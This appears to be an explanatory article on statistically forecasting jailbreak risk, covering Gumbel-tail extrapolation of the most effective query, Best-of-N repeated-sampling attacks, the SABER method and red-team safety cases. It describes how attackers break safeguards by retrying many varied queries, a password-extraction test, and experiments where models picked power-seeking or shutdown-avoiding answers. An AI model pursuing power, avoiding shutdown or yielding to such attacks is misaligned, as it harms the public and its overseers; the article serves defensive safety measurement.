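A shared query may not stay reliable for long. Players in Tensor Trust often changed their defences after a break-in, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the success rate of attacks from the same family against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated versions.

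### The argument in premises

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only in relation to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers have in mind, and the conditions under which they work. The case for using a sampled maximum as a proxy for the best jailbreak makes assumptions about all three. It has four premises:

1. The attacker's queries come from the distribution that the developer sampled.
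2. A small sample is enough to extrapolate to the extreme of that distribution.
3. A counted success is a real one.
4. The deployed system behaves like the tested model.

The conclusion is that the forecast maximum approximates the best attack at deployment, where "best" has to mean the most reliable single query. Even if all four premises hold, the forecast can greatly understate the danger from someone who can check answers and retry an unreliable query thousands of times.

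If the developer's test queries come from a different source than the attackers' queries, the estimate will usually be too low. Wu and Hilton warn that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common when an adversary chooses them. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against Grok 4.5 and found 63 universal jailbreaks (about 6%). Among 500 combinations assembled with expert guidance, they found 385 (77%), roughly twelve times the rate. If attackers were twelve times as likely as the developer's sampler to produce each kind of strong query, n of their queries would be as dangerous as 12n of the developer's, and the developer could correct the forecast by using a larger n. No value of n would be enough if attackers could write queries that the sampler would never produce.

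The estimate can also be too high. The developer's sampler may produce more effective queries than most real attackers do, or attackers may send fewer distinct queries than the developer assumed. A million messages that repeat the same 1,000 queries give only 1,000 chances to find a highly effective jailbreak, although the repeated queries are likely to be ones that work.

The extrapolation can fail in either direction. Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to a type that nearly always works, and that nothing about the other queries indicates that this type exists. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of this type, but a million queries at deployment would include about ten, so a forecast from the sample would probably be too low. The forecast would be too high if elicitation probabilities rose steadily within the sample but levelled off beyond it.

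Noise also pushes the estimate up, as it did for the worst paraphrases. If 1,000 queries all had a true rate of 1%, and the tester sampled 100 outputs from each, the highest measured rate would usually be 5% or 6%.

**The judge.** Mistakes by the judge can also push the estimate either way. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such mistakes on an attack success rate, and it applies equally to one query. If the judge catches a share a of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones, the measured rate is on average

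a · p + b · (1 − p)

With a = 80% and b = 1%, a query that works half the time has a measured rate of 40.5%, which is too low. A query that works one time in 10,000 has a measured rate of about 1%, which is 100 times too high. False alarms therefore matter most for the safest models. The false alarm rate may also differ between queries, in which case the query with the highest measured rate may be the one that triggers the most false alarms.

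A narrow definition of success has the opposite effect. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because computing it takes only one run of the model. They acknowledge that this measure misses outputs that give the same information in different words, so it understates how often a query draws out something harmful.

When deploying a model, developers often add filters, ban accounts and patch known jailbreaks, which makes a forecast for the model alone too high. The forecast will be too low if deployment adds a weakness that the test did not cover, such as a customer's own instructions to the model, or if the model behaves better during tests than in use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the model does not behave better during tests.

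Estimates that are too high are also a problem because, as Parulekar and Liu note, they can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place. A developer might still accept a method that reliably overestimates, but the four premises do not provide one, since the failure of any of them can make the estimate too high or too low. Two large errors may also cancel out and make a forecast look accurate.

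Clymer and colleagues designed their argument to err on the side of caution. It is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. A hypothetical developer records how long red-team members need to get each harmful request past the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before putting in that much effort. Several of the argument's premises resemble the four above, including that the test requests represent real ones. But it requires red-team members to be more competent on average than individual attackers, rather than equal to them, and to have competitive resources and good incentives. If the red team is much too strong, the estimate will overstate the risk.

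*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the same reasoning and gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might try much harder. It adds that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The red team also has to be stronger than the attackers, which is easier to achieve against some attackers than others. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues covers only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A developer worried about experts would find it much harder to show that its red team was stronger.

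## Forecasting the worst query from a small test

A test of 1,000 queries will probably not contain the most effective of the 100,000 queries that people send later. Jones and colleagues estimate how effective that query will be from how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as more of the test queries are included. If the increase from the best query in 100 to the best in 1,000 follows a regular pattern, the pattern may continue to the best in 100,000. The idea comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima.

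### Extreme value theory

Hydrologists have a similar problem when they use 50 years of records to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. Such a flood is probably not in the records, but they can look at how the heights of the largest recorded floods are spaced and extend the pattern.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem gives some grounds for this kind of forecast. It resembles the better-known result that averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, but it concerns the highest of n independent values. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, the shape belongs to one of three families.

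The Weibull family covers quantities with a hard upper limit, such as exam marks. The Fréchet family covers quantities like personal wealth, where the richest person in a large group may be many times richer than the richest in a small one. The Gumbel family lies between them. Its large values thin out roughly exponentially, so each time the threshold rises by a fixed step, the share of values above it falls by about the same factor. If one value in 100 exceeds 5 and one in 1,000 exceeds 6, then about one in 10,000 should exceed 7. A forecaster who knows that a quantity behaves this way can measure the step and use it to extrapolate to rarer values.

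### From probabilities to a straight line

Elicitation probabilities cannot exceed 1, and those in a single experiment can run from nearly 1 down to 10⁻⁴⁰. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into an elicitation score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, 0.01 has −1.53, 0.5 has 0.37 and 0.99 has 4.60. A higher probability always has a higher score, so the ranking of the queries stays the same. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1.

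Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with scores above ψ, which statisticians call the survival function. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale σ, it is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/σ))

For high scores, the term e^(−(ψ − μ)/σ) is close to zero. Since 1 − exp(−ε) ≈ ε when ε is small, taking logarithms gives

ln S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/σ

This is a straight line, aψ + b, with slope a = −1/σ and intercept b = μ/σ. The individual scores do not have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as the maxima of large batches do. A very high score is nearly always the highest in its batch, so above a high enough level, counting high scores and counting high batch maxima give lines that differ only by a constant.

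Now let q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

−ln n = a · q(n) + b

q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has ln n − b in the bracket, which does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version above. To turn the score back into Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, undo the two logarithms:

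−ln Q(n) = e^(−q(n)) = C · n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

The slope a is negative, so −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. This is a power law, and the Gumbel-tail method relies on it.

To fit the line, the tester ranks the m test queries by score and treats the i-th highest score as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries exceeds. This rule does not appear in the paper, but Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from one of the paper's figures. The tester then fits a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. With 1,000 test queries, those ten scores cover shares from about 1% down to 0.1%. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line to a share of 0.001%, so on a log scale the extrapolation covers twice the range of the fitted scores.

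### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the threshold for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the threshold for the top 0.1% is 0.01. For simplicity, we draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. Between them, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast reduces −ln p by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries.

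| Queries n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The probability rises tenfold between the first two rows but only doubles between the last two, because the forecast from the line approaches 1 but never exceeds it. A developer who multiplied the probability by ten at each step would forecast certain success at 100,000 queries and a probability above 1 after that.

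In this example, a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.6. With the sign printed in the paper, the formula would give 0.99 at 10,000 queries instead of 0.05. Such forecasts could not have achieved the accuracy the paper reports, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

The same line gives the other two measures of risk. For behaviour frequency, the tester puts the threshold's score into the line and reads off the share of queries above it. Here, about one query in 47 million would work more than half the time. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using measured values for ordinary queries and the forecast for any query rarer than the test could show.

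### The misuse experiments

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics, ten chemical and nine biological. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries from one general instruction. The researchers removed queries that contained a key term from the answer, to imitate an attacker who does not know it. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

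The researchers then split the queries for each topic into a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. Because they could measure every query in both sets, they could compare each forecast with the actual maximum.

The comparison method is a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the elicitation scores in the test and computes the maximum that curve would produce among n queries. The baseline therefore extrapolates from typical queries, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores.

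The Gumbel-tail method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the baseline by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The table gives some of the averages by size of test and deployment.

| Method and test size | 10,000 queries | 50,000 queries | 90,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail, 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail, 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal, 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
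| Log-normal, 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

Larger tests helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. With only 100 test queries, the two methods did about equally well at forecasting the worst of 10,000 or 50,000 queries. The better result at 90,000 may be partly luck, since 100,000 queries allow only one split of that size per topic and model.

Although the average error was a factor of 50, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%, the figure Jones and colleagues give in their summary for general readers.

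Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence per topic, not how often a query drew out a harmful answer. The actual maxima ranged from near 1 down to about 10⁻⁴⁰, and a forecast of 10⁻²⁰ for a true value of 10⁻¹⁹ counted as a success, although no attacker could tell the two apart. The average absolute errors were below 0.02, but errors that small are easy to achieve when most of the probabilities are close to zero. These experiments are good evidence that the highest scores often fall near a straight line, but much weaker evidence about the range that matters for jailbreaks, where a query works at least about one time in 100.

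For behaviour frequency, the researchers measured something that happens more often, the probability of a key term given the words before it in the fixed sentence. They made a forecast only when fewer than one query in m was above the threshold. The average error fell from 0.84 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 0.76 with 1,000, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the Gumbel-tail error. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which queries happened to be in the test, and a developer with one test set cannot average that out.

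For aggregate risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The deployments went up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers had only 100,000 per topic, so the larger deployments contained repeated queries.

### Why the forecasts tend to be high

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate they would expect from an unbiased method. But a forecaster who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the risk about 63% of the time. As an estimate of Q(n), the Gumbel-tail method is therefore biased upward more than the comparison with 50% suggests.

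Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to how the method places its ten points. In a test of 1,000 queries, it assigns the highest score a rarity of one in 1,001. The true rarity of that score varies from test to test, and its average on a log scale is about one in 1,800. The tenth-highest score is placed more accurately, at one in 100 compared with an average of about one in 105. The scores therefore seem to rise over a shorter range of rarity than they do, and the line overshoots when extended. A different rule for placing the points can remove this part of the bias.

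Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating the upward bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They recommend making the forecast as accurate as possible and then deliberately adding a margin.

### The test with repeated sampling

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to measuring jailbreaks. They sent queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 outputs from each, and measured the share that contained the topic's key term anywhere. If fewer than ten queries on a topic produced the term, they sampled 500 outputs from each, because a measured rate of zero has no finite score and the line needs ten points. They used 10,000 queries in total, with tests of 100 to 1,000 and deployments of 1,000 to 10,000. One of the two instructions for writing queries made the task harder by requiring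 each query to state the question openly.

The evaluation excluded topics where some query in a first small sample already worked at least half the time, since a developer would not need a forecast to see the danger there. On the rest, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The main text gives the average absolute error as 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12. The larger figure may be a mistake, since it is so close to the error in orders of magnitude. Both are lower than the 0.29 from using the highest rate in the test as the forecast.

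The forecast is most useful when no query in the test reached 0.5 but one at deployment did. It was above 0.5 in 75% of these cases, and its average absolute error was 0.16, compared with 0.57 when the highest rate in the test was used as the forecast. However, the paper doesn't give a corresponding false-alarm rate, which matters because a forecaster who always predicted a value above 0.5 would detect every case.

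Sampling noise may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because it affects both the forecast and the "actual" maximum. Even if all the queries were equally effective, a forecast fitted to the noise in the test could come close to the highest rate measured at deployment. This matters less when the maximum is around 0.5, where 100 outputs give a standard error of five percentage points. Parulekar and Liu suggest basing the forecast on more precise estimates for individual queries, which would reduce the problem.

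This experiment was small because the method requires many outputs. Testing 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each takes 100,000 outputs per topic. Since the line depends only on the top ten scores, Jones and colleagues propose to stop sampling early from queries unlikely to score in the top ten. They also suggest importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later developed for this purpose.

### Other behaviours and a use in red-teaming

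The method also did well outside misuse. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model to set up its role, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-choice questions under each. One choice was always a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The Gumbel-tail method forecast the highest probability of that choice with an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score.

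They then used forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. To find the single most effective query, the tester could generate many queries with a cheap model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or at most a tenth as many with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 settings, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Forecast accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts tended to be too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

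### A forecast without a line

Angell and colleagues used a different forecasting method, which did not involve fitting a line. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests to a test set and the other 70% to a deployment set. They took the share F(τ) of test queries above a threshold τ and computed the chance, 1 − (1 − F(τ))ⁿ, that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ. The predictions closely matched the results for the deployment set.

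This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the forecast required little extrapolation. The method also cannot forecast anything worse than the worst query already measured, since F(τ) is zero above that level. And the random split put rewordings of the same request in both sets. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a given request landed in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so the "unseen" queries were almost all new wordings of requests that the test had covered. The experiment shows that good estimates for individual queries carry over to similar queries, but not whether they carry over to new requests.

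### Ten points fix the line

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast from ten scores is sensitive to chance. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third, and ordinary least squares does somewhat worse. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the forecast for a million queries from 0.26 to either 0.13 or 0.40.

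Fitting the line to more points reduces this noise but also brings in more ordinary queries, whose scores may follow a different pattern. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the error to fall and then rise as the number of points grows, unless the tail is straight. In one of their tests, which measured how improbable recorded chatbot answers were according to a model, the average error grew about sixfold when they went from ten points to 500. A larger test set avoids the trade-off because it provides more points from equally far up the tail. A developer can at least report a range instead of a single number, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among their planned improvements.

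### The tail may not have begun

The theorem about maxima describes what happens as samples become very large, so it does not establish that 1,000 queries are enough or that the family has to be Gumbel. Jones and colleagues justify choosing Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a language model's average error falls along a power law as computing power increases. Picking the best of n queries is also a form of optimization, so they suggest that the error of the best query, −ln p, might fall with n in the same way. This analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it.

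The line can give a wrong forecast because the tail is curved, or because the test happens to contain none of a rare and unusually effective type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment to produce the second problem. They told a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret, then sent it queries that tried to extract the password. About 0.3% of the queries were of a much stronger type. A test of 44 queries had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecasts were usually too low. A more flexible curve would not have fixed this, because the test contained no information about the stronger type.

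They also tried real user messages, using 85,601 marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each message, they measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven unmodified models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

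This is the most serious evidence against the method so far, but the test was severe. Each forecast used only 44 messages, so the ten points covered the top 22% of the distribution, which is too much to count as a tail. Beginning an answer with an offensive word is also very different from giving dangerous instructions. In another experiment with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum used larger tests, and deployments ten times the size of those tests. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near a ceiling while the line continues past it, but their further checks were inconclusive. A developer who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge the direction of the error.

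*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) also made forecasts that were too low, though for a different kind of tail. It fitted curves to the severity of factual and other errors by 21 open models and used the curves to predict how many errors would be catastrophic. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and none was too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the forecast error by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, measured the forecast error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, which hardly changed the model's other behaviour, cut the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of about three. But an accurate forecast does not imply a safe model. In one run without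 safeguards, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

Jones and colleagues propose a less drastic option once a model is in use, which is to keep measuring elicitation probabilities on incoming queries and refit the line as queries accumulate. A bend in the tail or a new type of query would then show up in the data, though this may come too late to help with the most serious harms.

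### The distance to real deployments

The longest extrapolation in the misuse tests with separate deployment sets went from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues explain that measuring the true maximum at that scale would be too expensive, and argue that a billion queries is only a little further along a log-log plot.

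That argument holds if the line stays straight, which is disputed. Each further tenfold increase gives rarer types of query a chance to appear and magnifies any error in the slope. Simulating ordinary traffic does not easily solve the problem, since Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's version of this approach loses resolution when events are rare enough. The tests do support a more modest use, such as forecasting the results of 100,000 attempts at one kind of harm from careful measurements of 1,000 of them, which is within the range where the forecasts have been tested.

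That track record comes from older models. The original experiments used Claude models from 2024, and the later tests used open models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may refuse so consistently that fewer than ten queries in a test have a measurable success rate, which would leave the method too little data to fit.

### The model or the prompts

Pernice and Aranguri object that the power law may reflect the prompts more than the model. Each point on the line is a different query, so a regular pattern could come from the dataset's mix of mild and severe requests. They ask how often a model fails on a single prompt, which they regard as a different question from the one the forecast answers.

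The evidence suggests that the target model and the source of the queries both matter. The eleven models in Schwarzer and Niekum's test had very different errors on the same collection of toxic messages, and training alone changed the shape of the tail. In one red-teaming example, Jones and colleagues kept the target the same and changed only the model that wrote the queries. The queries from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher maximum than those from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their maximum rose faster as the number of queries grew.

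A developer can accept this dependence on the prompts, since the risk after release also depends on what people send. But each forecast applies only to a particular model and source of queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test in the password experiment from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose more than fourfold. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Queries from a human attacker, or from the query-writing model under a different instruction, could produce a tail with another slope.

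## How success grows with the number of attempts

The most effective query matters most to an attacker who needs an input that works reliably. An attacker who can recognise a good answer can use a much weaker query and keep trying. Testers measure this risk with ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In each attempt, the attacker sends one query for the request, and the judge labels the model's single output.

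Let θ be the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. ASR@N averages the chance of at least one success over the requests in the test:

ASR@N = average over requests of [1 − (1 − θ)^N]

If the attack writes a new query for each attempt, θ is the average elicitation probability of the queries it produces for a given request. ASR@N for that request is then the expected aggregate risk of N such queries.

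### The Best-of-N attack

Hughes, Price and colleagues made this kind of attack well known with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which appeared in December 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their attack made random changes to a request and tried again, up to 10,000 times, until the model complied. It succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced both, but later research still builds on the shape of the curve. For most of the models they tested, it resembled a power law:

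−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

When ASR@N is close to 1, −ln(ASR@N) is close to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests that the model has refused every time. At 90% success, for example, −ln(ASR@N) is 0.105 and the share refused every time is 0.1. In this range, a power law means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor. Feng and colleagues note that the slope b varies a lot between combinations of attack, model and judge, and that a tester cannot know it in advance.

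### One average, many curves

Public test results often give only the success rate for a single attempt. In November 2026, for example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed single-attempt success rates against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 1.4% for requests for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. The tests include attacks that take several turns, so one attempt may involve several messages.

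Sets of requests with the same average single-attempt success rate can have different success rates after many attempts. The table gives ASR@N for three invented sets, all with an average single-attempt rate of 1.4%.

| Set of requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1.4% of the time | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 14% of requests succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 1.4% | 9% | 14% |
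| 1.4% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The top row is the highest curve that an average of 1.4% allows, and the bottom row is the lowest. Uneven success rates across requests lower the curve because an attacker gains nothing from breaking the same request many times. A single-attempt rate of 1.4% could therefore mean a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 independent attempts. For a single-attempt rate of 2.9%, the upper end is 95%.

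Attackers may differ as much as requests do. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming arena, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success. Someone who made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, with a 2.8% chance on each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up early, but differences in skill could also be part of the reason.

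### How exponentials average to a power law

The power law is puzzling at first, because an exponential eventually falls much faster than a power law, and the chance of failing on any single request falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with the Best-of-N data, which covered 159 harmful requests. The curve for each request fell exponentially, while for most models the curve for the average across requests followed a power law.

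Their explanation is that some requests have success rates very close to zero. Suppose that, for small θ, the density of requests with success rate θ is C · θ^(b−1). Since (1 − θ)^N ≈ e^(−Nθ) when θ is small, the unbroken share after many attempts is

1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ C · θ^(b−1) · e^(−Nθ) dθ

Substituting u = Nθ moves N outside the integral:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

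The remaining integral, written Γ(b), does not depend on N, so the unbroken share falls as a power law with exponent b. A smaller b means more requests have a per-attempt success probability close to zero, so the curve rises more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in N implies this density near zero.

Grouping requests by success rate shows the same effect without the integral. Suppose half of the requests each succeed on one attempt in 10, a quarter on one in 100, an eighth on one in 1,000, and so on. The table compares the whole set with a single request from the easiest group.

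| Attempts | Chance that one request at 10% is unbroken | Unbroken share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks most of one more group of requests, leaving about half as many requests unbroken. The number of unbroken requests therefore falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with an exponent of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3.

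This also explains why the unbroken share fell faster than any power law on Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the set had no requests with a per-attempt success rate close enough to zero to slow the decline.

### The hardest requests and the easiest queries

At large N, attacks have already succeeded on the easy requests, so further growth in ASR@N depends on the hardest ones. A worst-query forecast, such as one from the Gumbel-tail method, extrapolates from the most effective queries, which are at the other end of the distribution. A developer therefore cannot work out the growth of ASR@N from a worst-query forecast, or the forecast from that growth.

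ASR@N can be high even if the worst-query risk is low, just as many weak queries together can produce a high aggregate risk. It can also be low when the worst-query risk is high. If one request in a set of 100 has a query that works 90% of the time and the other 99 requests never succeed, the worst-query risk is 0.9, but ASR@N never rises above 1%. A developer who saw only the ASR@N curve would think the model was very safe, although an attacker who wanted that one harmful answer could get it almost at once.

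### SABER: a forecast from 100 attempts

Forecasting ASR@N by putting each request's success rate from a small test into the formula gives results that are too low. A request with θ = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, in which case its forecast chance of success is zero for any number of attempts. Its actual chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER, which estimates how many of the apparently unbreakable requests would break with more attempts. It assumes that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

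θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

Near zero, the second factor is close to 1, so the density has the form that produces a power law with exponent α. The tester counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. Requests with one, two or three successes help the tester estimate how many of the requests with none are probably just below the test's detection limit.

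For large N, the Beta distribution gives

1 − ASR@N ≈ c · N^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. The tester has already measured the success rate after some smaller number of attempts N₀. Writing the same equation for N₀ and dividing one by the other removes c:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@N₀) · (N₀/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version, because it starts from a measured point. It was the most accurate of their three versions in most cases. If ASR@100 is 50% and α is 0.3, the forecast is 75% at 1,000 attempts and about 87% at 10,000 (1 − 0.5 × (100/10,000)^0.3).

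A Beta distribution of single-attempt success rates with α = 0.3 and a mean of 2.9% would produce roughly this curve, with about half of the requests broken after 100 attempts. If every request had the same 2.9% rate, 95% would be broken after 100 attempts.

### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, according to both the paper's abstract and the 12 results in its main table. The simple method that uses each request's measured rate was off by 12.04 points. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points, which is probably a mistake.

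The largest error was about six percentage points, a forecast of 82.5% against a measured 88.6%. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points, which is still small. The method was also less accurate when the number of attempts varied between requests, as it would in records of real traffic.

An error in percentage points looks small when nearly every request breaks. In eight of the 12 cases, the measured ASR@1000 was above 92%. In one of them, SABER forecast 99.71% and the measured value was 99.97%. The forecast was off by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it made the share of unbroken requests about ten times too high. This hardly matters to a developer who has already decided that the model fails the test, but it matters more to one who wants to know whether a few especially dangerous requests will stay unbroken.

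The 12 results in the main table also cover only a tenfold increase in attempts. When Feng and colleagues forecast ASR@1000 from 50 attempts per request, a twentyfold increase, the average error was 2.3 points. An error in α matters more when the forecast covers a larger increase. In the example above, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the forecast for 10,000 attempts from 87% to 80%, and raising it to 0.4 would increase the forecast to 92%. The error has a far greater effect on estimates of how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. Reaching 95% would take about 10 million attempts with α = 0.2, about 215,000 with 0.3, and about 32,000 with 0.4.

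Feng and colleagues also tried this reverse calculation. Their three published estimates of the attempts needed to reach 95% were within 20% of the true numbers. But the true numbers ranged from 223 to 484, and the test had already used 200 attempts per request, so the forecasts barely went beyond the data.

The exponent also explains why one attack can overtake another as attempts increase. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the request had overtaken one that used a model trained to write jailbreaks by the fifteenth attempt. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but it left more requests with almost no chance of success. After 1,000 attempts, the success rates by one judge's scoring were 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for the trained model. Forecasting only the attack that was strongest on a single attempt would have missed the more dangerous one.

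### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that ASR@N does not follow a true power law. In his experiments, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 in the range of 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share by about 20% at an exponent of 0.1 and by 99% at an exponent of 2.

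Some of this drift would occur even if SABER's assumption were correct, because the power law from a Beta distribution holds only at large N and the curve is flatter before that. The continued rise is the evidence against a fixed exponent.

Biroli's model treats the chance that a query produces a harmful output as the product of two factors, one that depends on the request but not on temperature, and one that varies randomly between versions of the request and changes with temperature. Averaged over the versions, the success rates of different requests roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This distribution has fewer very hard requests than a Beta distribution. In the grouped example, each group would be less than half the size of the one before, and the ratio would keep shrinking. A forecast with a fixed exponent would therefore underestimate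 the success of a long attack.

He fitted his model to tests with up to 100 versions of each request and forecast the results for up to 10,000, on two Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. His forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A Beta forecast from the same data was off by about 1.7 on the smaller model and nearly 2 on the larger. With a stricter judge, his model again did better than the Beta forecast, and a plain power law did worst.

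The two forecasts sometimes differ very little in practice. On the smaller model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when fewer than one in a thousand requests still had no successful jailbreak. On the larger model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts.

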